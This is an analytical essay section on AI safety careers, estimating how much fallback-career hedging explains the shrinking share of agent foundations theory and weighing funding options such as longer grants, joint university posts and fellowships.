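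In the worked model's earlier example, with an average leaning of 0.5 toward experiments, the hedge accounted for about 20 points of the drop in theory's share and belief for 16. If the fallback itself had produced 0.2 of that 0.5, the hedge would account for about 27 points and belief for about 10. Theory's share would be the same in both cases, and the researchers would give the same reasons for their choices.

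To detect such an effect, one would have to track people's opinions as their security changes while the evidence stays the same. Ngo's career is suggestive. He was fairly dismissive of agent foundations for his first five years in AI safety, then took it up after leaving OpenAI. Kulveit pointed out that working at DeepMind and OpenAI had given Ngo some of the resources that let him work on whatever interests him. Ngo agrees that he has money and prestige from OpenAI, but says he changed his mind because he reassessed the field. Both explanations could be true, and a single career isn't enough to separate them.

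### What each explanation predicts

The table compares the hedge with its rivals on six points where they might differ. Each column assumes that the cause acts alone.

| | Hedge | Belief | Funding and posts | Visible results | Skills on arrival | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers with savings | More theory | No difference | More theory, as they can work unpaid | They last longer in theory | No difference | A few careers |
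| People already skilled in machine learning | Freer to try theory | No difference | Go where the posts are | Experiments, if they get results faster | Mostly experiments | Most seem to do experiments |
| A jump in outside pay | Newcomers move to experiments | No change | Little change | No change | More programmers, after a delay | No direct test |
| New money for theory | Growth, mainly because careers are safer | Little change | Rapid growth | Theorists last longer | Growth limited by the supply of mathematicians | A new team of established theorists |
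| Short timelines | More theory, as fallbacks matter less | Less theory | Less theory, if funders want quick results | Less theory | Little retraining | MIRI closed its theory team |
| Growth of governance | Mainly practical policy | Theory and practice could both grow | Growth where governments and donors pay | Some from people like Alice | Growth if policy people arrive | Fast growth, but no split between theory and practice |

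None of the rows clearly supports the hedge explanation, though the one on savings comes closest. Ngo turned to theory after well-paid jobs, and Wentworth had been a data scientist before becoming an independent researcher. But savings also let people do research that nobody will fund. Even a good survey showing that richer researchers prefer theory would have to rule out that explanation, for example by looking only at people with equally secure funding.

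Short timelines count against the hedge as the main cause of the shift. People who expect AI to transform the economy soon have less use for a fallback career, so hedgers among them would be expected to do more theory. MIRI's leaders and Open Philanthropy's reviewers both thought that short timelines made theory less useful. They were judging other people's research, so their views don't rule out hedging by individual researchers, but any pull toward hedging faces a strong argument in the other direction.

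The row on existing skills also counts mildly against the hedge explanation. The hedge gives experienced machine-learning engineers little reason to avoid theory, yet most of them seem to do experiments. One exception is Wentworth, who does theory even though, by his own estimate, he has an excellent outside option. Nobody has run a proper test, which would compare engineers and recent mathematics graduates who hold the same views about what matters.

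New money for theory has attracted people quickly. Resolution assembled an agent foundations team of five within months of its founding in 2026, and the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is another recent source of funding for theory. But Resolution's hires were already theorists, so the team shows that funding had limited how many theorists could find a post, and it shows little about newcomers. If Resolution or another group starts to offer secure junior posts and many people now doing experiments apply, that would show that they had preferred theory all along. It wouldn't show whether they had stayed away because they feared failing later or because there were no jobs.

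There isn't enough evidence to interpret the other two rows. The share of researchers doing experiments has risen along with outside pay for experimenters, but the models they study have also become more capable, so either could explain the shift. For governance, the hedge explanation predicts growth in practical policy work but not in theory, and existing headcounts don't separate the two.

### An estimate of the hedge's share

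A rough calculation can narrow the range for agent foundations. McAleese's figures imply 12 theorists to 98 other technical researchers in 2017 and 8 to 596 in 2025, so the odds of being a theorist fell by a factor of about nine. When causes each multiply the odds, their effects can be added in any order on a logarithmic scale. Using this scale is a convention, like averaging over orders in the earlier example, but it simplifies the arithmetic.

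The closure of MIRI's theory team, which wasn't a case of hedging, accounts for 37% of the fall on this scale. Some of its members kept doing theory but weren't counted, so the table below also includes a smaller fall, from 11% to 4% of the field.

Suppose that, over the same period, outside pay for experimenters doubled relative to outside pay for theorists, and that everyone had a 60% chance of needing a fallback. The table uses the response rates that Wiswall and Zafar found among students.

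| Rise in odds from 1% more pay | Hedge's share of a fall from 11% to 1.3% | Hedge's share of a fall from 11% to 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | 30% | about 60% |
| 0.275% | 5% | 11% |
| 0.15% | 3% | 6% |

As in the earlier comparison, the top row is probably too high, and the lower rows may be too low for newcomers. Doubling the lower rates, which roughly matches the response of first- and second-year students, gives a range of 6% to 21%.

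Many people arrive with machine-learning skills and so gain little from the hedge, and some who respond to outside pay would prefer the outside job anyway. Both considerations would lower these figures. Others, such as the influence of a fallback on belief and the tendency of experimenters to train more experimenters, would raise them. The size of these adjustments is unknown, as is the true change in relative pay. The hedge could explain more than a third of even the smaller fall only if researchers responded more than three times as strongly as the students did at the middle rate, or if the difference in pay had grown far more.

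A similar calculation isn't possible for governance theory because there are no separate counts of it over time. A reasonable judgement, rather than a measurement, is that the hedge explains between 5% and 20% of the fall in agent foundations' share of technical alignment research, with about 10% as the best guess. The true figure could be close to zero, and one above a third would be surprising.

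## What the hedge costs and gives the field

Even if the hedge explains only a tenth of the fall in theory's share, it could matter to the field. A good fallback affects who can risk trying alignment work, how freely they can quit, and where they later use their skills. Some of these effects help the field even as theory's share shrinks.

### Who can afford to try

Alignment programmes turn down most applicants. Kidd of MATS thinks many of those rejected would do best to apply for a computer science PhD or build their skills at an ordinary technology company. He admits that this can be deeply unsatisfying for people who expect AGI soon.

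The advice suits an experimenter, who will come back from a year of engineering better at the work they applied for. A theorist who follows it earns a living but learns little that an agent foundations group wants. Someone without savings may therefore be able to risk trying experimental work but not theory. If experimental work hadn't offered a fallback, this person might have stayed out of alignment altogether, so the field has gained an experimenter without losing a theorist. Nobody has counted such people, but some readers of Wentworth's guide were waiting for a safety net, which suggests that they exist.

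### The freedom to resign

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which set out in 2023 to solve superintelligence alignment within four years. Both resigned in May 2024. *The Breaking Point* (2025) quotes Leike's public statement that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

People who can easily find other work are freer to resign like this, and an employer has more reason to listen to them before they do. But Leike didn't have to leave alignment, and by January 2026 he was co-leading alignment science at Anthropic, as Kidd mentioned on The Cognitive Revolution. He needed a second alignment employer, and as one of the best-known people in the field he could expect to find one. A junior experimenter can't count on that, so general engineering skills may do more for their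 independence. Theorists could gain the same freedom if more organisations hired them, even if their skills remained hard to sell elsewhere.

### Working close to current models

The hedge also moves people toward the systems that companies are building. In the same interview, Kidd said the last 10 to 20 years seem to show that theory alone isn't enough and needs to develop alongside experiments, though he said he could be wrong. He gave debate and control as examples of research that had to wait for better models.

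Experiments don't always require a job at a frontier lab. Kidd pointed to excellent interpretability research on openly available models such as Qwen and DeepSeek, which are about as capable as frontier models were a year or so earlier. He thinks newer models matter more for studying whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one.

The hedge deserves credit only for people who wouldn't have done such experiments anyway.

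### More researchers, fewer theorists

A made-up example shows how the hedge can enlarge the field while reducing theory's share. Suppose 100 people would enter alignment if all agendas led to equally good fallbacks, and 30 of them would choose theory. With a better fallback for experimenters, 60 more people enter to do experiments, and six of the 30 theorists switch to experiments. The last column shows what happens if ten of the 60 later switch to theory.

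| | Equal fallbacks | Better fallback for experimenters | After ten change to theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimenters | 70 | 136 | 126 |
| Theorists | 30 | 24 | 34 |
| Total | 100 | 160 | 160 |
| Theory's share | 30% | 15% | 21% |

When people choose an agenda, a better fallback for experimenters can only draw them away from theory. The number of theorists rises only if enough of the extra entrants, here more than six, later switch to theory. Some people do switch, as Ngo did when he took up agent foundations after working at OpenAI. But Rogers-Smith worried that people who spend a few years building skills tend to stay where they are, and Myers found that scientists are expensive to redirect. The number of theorists therefore seems more likely to fall than to rise.

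Whether that leaves the field worse off depends mostly on how valuable theory is. From the first column to the second, the field gains 66 experimenters and loses six theorists. Assuming all experimenters are equally useful, that is a net loss only if a theorist is worth more than 11 experimenters. People who think experiments can't solve alignment would say a theorist is worth far more than that, while most of Open Philanthropy's reviewers in 2016 would presumably have said far less.

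The hedge has two further drawbacks that depend less on this judgement. First, when nobody knows which agenda will work, it is hard to spare any of the last few people working on one. McAleese counted eight people in agent foundations, so losing one would remove an eighth of its researchers. Second, the hedge favours theorists with savings, which don't make them better at philosophy or mathematics.

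### Safety training and capabilities teams

In 2023, MATS responded to critics who said that programmes like it encouraged "talent that ends up furthering capabilities", and called the concern real and important. The exit figures are fairly low, but they don't measure how much harm each exit does.

*The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, prompted a debate about this. One reader imagined 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, with MATS sending 500 more people to each side. The ratio would fall from 10:1 to 7:1, because 500 people add 50% to the smaller group but only 5% to the larger. Even a programme that lost half its trainees to capabilities would therefore improve the balance. This assumes that the ratio is what matters. If the main danger is that powerful AI arrives too soon, 500 more capabilities researchers do harm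 however many safety researchers join.

Someone from MATS guessed that one typical new safety researcher makes up for about 100 new capabilities researchers, and thought ten wasn't crazy. MATS alumni hold eight safety jobs for every capabilities job, so on this guess the programme does between 80 and 800 times as much good as harm. The guess comes from inside the programme, but even the lower figure would have to be more than 80 times too high to reverse the conclusion. A capabilities researcher would then do more than eight times as much harm as a safety researcher does good.

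Averages can also hide a few people who have very large effects. Another reader pointed out that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew, loosely speaking, out of earlier efforts to interest people in AI risk, and thought that counting them would probably make the record of such efforts strongly negative. The grantmaker replied that anyone who counts the labs as a harm must also count the whole movement against catastrophic risks as a benefit, and added that AI now attracts so many other people and so much other money that new recruits from the safety community speed it up much less than the early ones did. This second argument is convincing for an engineer who joins a large pretraining team, but less so for the rare trainee who founds the next lab. The grantmaker's team, which gave away over $150 million in 2025, funds programmes of this kind, including MATS.

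Many trainees would have worked on capabilities anyway. One alumnus told MATS that they would plausibly have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old machine-learning job, where the technical problems were harder. If they later join a capabilities team, safety training will have delayed the move and perhaps made them slightly less useful there. The field contributes more to capabilities teams when it teaches machine learning to a mathematician who would otherwise never have learned it.

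Research can also help capabilities teams without anyone changing jobs. Kidd said on The Cognitive Revolution that "all safety work is capabilities work". His example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which researchers developed partly for safety and made chatbots useful enough to sell. Empirical alignment work in general has this drawback, and the hedge adds to it only by bringing in more people.

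### Advice about joining a frontier lab

People who advise against working at frontier labs doubt that the jobs are a good way to build skills. They argue that labs are so selective that anyone who gets an offer can already do good research elsewhere, and that high turnover and scarce mentoring make labs poor places to learn. If so, a lab job adds little to the fallback of someone able to get one. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* objects that methods for inspecting and aligning models also help companies turn them into products. The more the methods help companies, the more harmful critics will consider the job, but the better it is as a hedge, because the skills are more marketable.

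Supporters answer that a lab can't use alignment research unless it employs people who understand it. Labs also teach some beginners. Anthropic gives its safety fellows close mentoring and about $15,000 of computing power a month. According to Granted AI, a directory of grants, over 40% of the first cohort went on to work full-time on safety at the company. That counts against the claim that labs are bad places to learn, at least for fellows, though the programme may have chosen people who were already nearly ready to be hired.

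Opponents warn that a researcher who makes an important discovery at a lab may have signed an agreement not to take it elsewhere. A researcher who leaves under such an agreement keeps their marketable skills but may have to abandon the research they left to continue. But a few years of lab pay can provide enough savings to fund theoretical work. For a would-be theorist, those savings may be the best reason to take the job, provided they eventually leave.

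### What could make theory less risky

Funders and universities could make theory a safer career choice in several ways. The worked model can be used to compare them roughly, assuming that alignment posts pay $100,000 and that each improvement applies only to theorists.

| Improvement for theorists | Theory's share |
|---|---|
| None | 27% |
| Chance of a lasting post rises from 40% to 80% | 28% |
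| Alignment pay rises to $236,000 | 39% |
| Both of these | 55% |
| Fallback rises from $90,000 to $150,000 | 38% |

Security alone has almost no effect here, because a theorist who keeps the alignment post earns only $10,000 more than one who loses it. Security would matter more to someone who values the work only while doing it. The table also assumes that researchers respond strongly to money. At the middle response rate from Wiswall and Zafar's students, even the largest change would be about five points.

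**Longer grants.** Dovetail, an agent foundations group, offered a ten-week fellowship in 2025 that could turn into a full-time year, paid for by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. In *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, the organiser expected that another few months with the same people would have a much better chance of producing results. Granted AI lists a 2026 Schmidt Sciences programme that offers up to $1 million for one to three years, and more for larger projects. It covers many kinds of safety research but is for people at universities and research organisations, so an independent theorist would need to find a host.

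If the hedge matters, longer grants should draw more newcomers without savings into theory but make little difference to tenured professors. The main drawback is that funders have to commit for longer in a subject where it is hard to tell whether anyone is making progress. Funders with a fixed budget would also be able to give fewer people a first chance.

MATS offers a funded extension that starts about two weeks after the main programme and lasts six to twelve months. During the programme, staff help fellows with grant applications. This support should keep theorists from taking software jobs between grants. It should matter less to experimenters, who can more easily leave and return. But only people who have already won a place can get it.

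One reader of the Coefficient Giving post proposed something closer to insurance, for people who try to start projects that help the field grow. Anyone who failed and couldn't find another decent job would get $2,000 to $5,000 a month for five years. The reader expected most people to find work within a few months, so the scheme might cost little. A version for theorists would directly replace the career hedge. But it would weaken the incentive to look for work, and somebody would have to decide which jobs count as decent.

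A worse problem with paying people to stay out of capabilities work is that others might move toward it in order to be paid to stay away. People raised this objection when someone suggested that alignment organisations hire spare researchers to keep them out of capabilities.

Higher starting pay for theory work should attract beginners who prefer theory but now choose experiments. Resolution's salaries start at $236,000, the figure in the table, but a newcomer to theory will see much lower offers. In early 2026, Principia offered $40,000 to $50,000 for a six-month theory contract in London, and longer appointments depended partly on new funding. *Announcing*, Iliad's notice about its autumn 2026 programmes, promises mathematical fellows $6,000 a month for travel and housing. Anthropic's fellows get $3,850 a week, about $16,700 a month.

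Offering a frontier lab's salary would also attract people who mainly want the money. Dovetail's organiser accepted three of 14 applicants, and already had to reject some who were "clearly not in it for the agent foundations". At the higher salary there would be many more of these applicants, and they would have more reason to hide their motives.

**Joint university posts.** Principles of Intelligence, a nonprofit formerly called PIBBSS, advertised two-year postdoctoral posts for 2026 with the Fields Institute, a mathematics institute in Toronto. The posts pay 70,000 to 90,000 Canadian dollars a year for work on the mathematics of interpretability. A mathematician in such a post can publish and collect references, so alignment work harms an academic career less. If that harm is the main thing deterring mathematicians, these posts should attract more applicants with recent PhDs. People with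 secure university jobs can try a shorter placement. *Research Residency, PIBBSS × Iliad*, a call from late 2025, offered $6,000 to $15,000 for six weeks, in London or remotely.

The drawback is that academic journals and hiring committees influence what people work on. The physicist who joined ARC found that papers meant to suit both academia and alignment did little for either. The Toronto posts are also for interpretability theory, so they don't directly support agent foundations.

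In the model, marketable training that raises a theorist's fallback pay to $150,000 helps about as much as raising their alignment pay by $136,000 a year, and it would probably cost far less. Iliad ran a three-week introduction to technical alignment in August 2026 and gave each student $5,000 for travel and housing. An earlier version of the course was mostly mathematics, but on the reinforcement learning day, students could choose between a theoretical problem sheet and coding exercises.

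A theorist would probably need several months of training, rather than a few days of coding, to become a machine-learning engineer, perhaps spread over the first two years of a grant. If the hedge affects which agenda people choose, mathematicians who are offered that training should be more willing to start in theory, since they would no longer need to choose experiments to have a fallback career. But the training would take time from their research and make it easier for capabilities teams to hire them.
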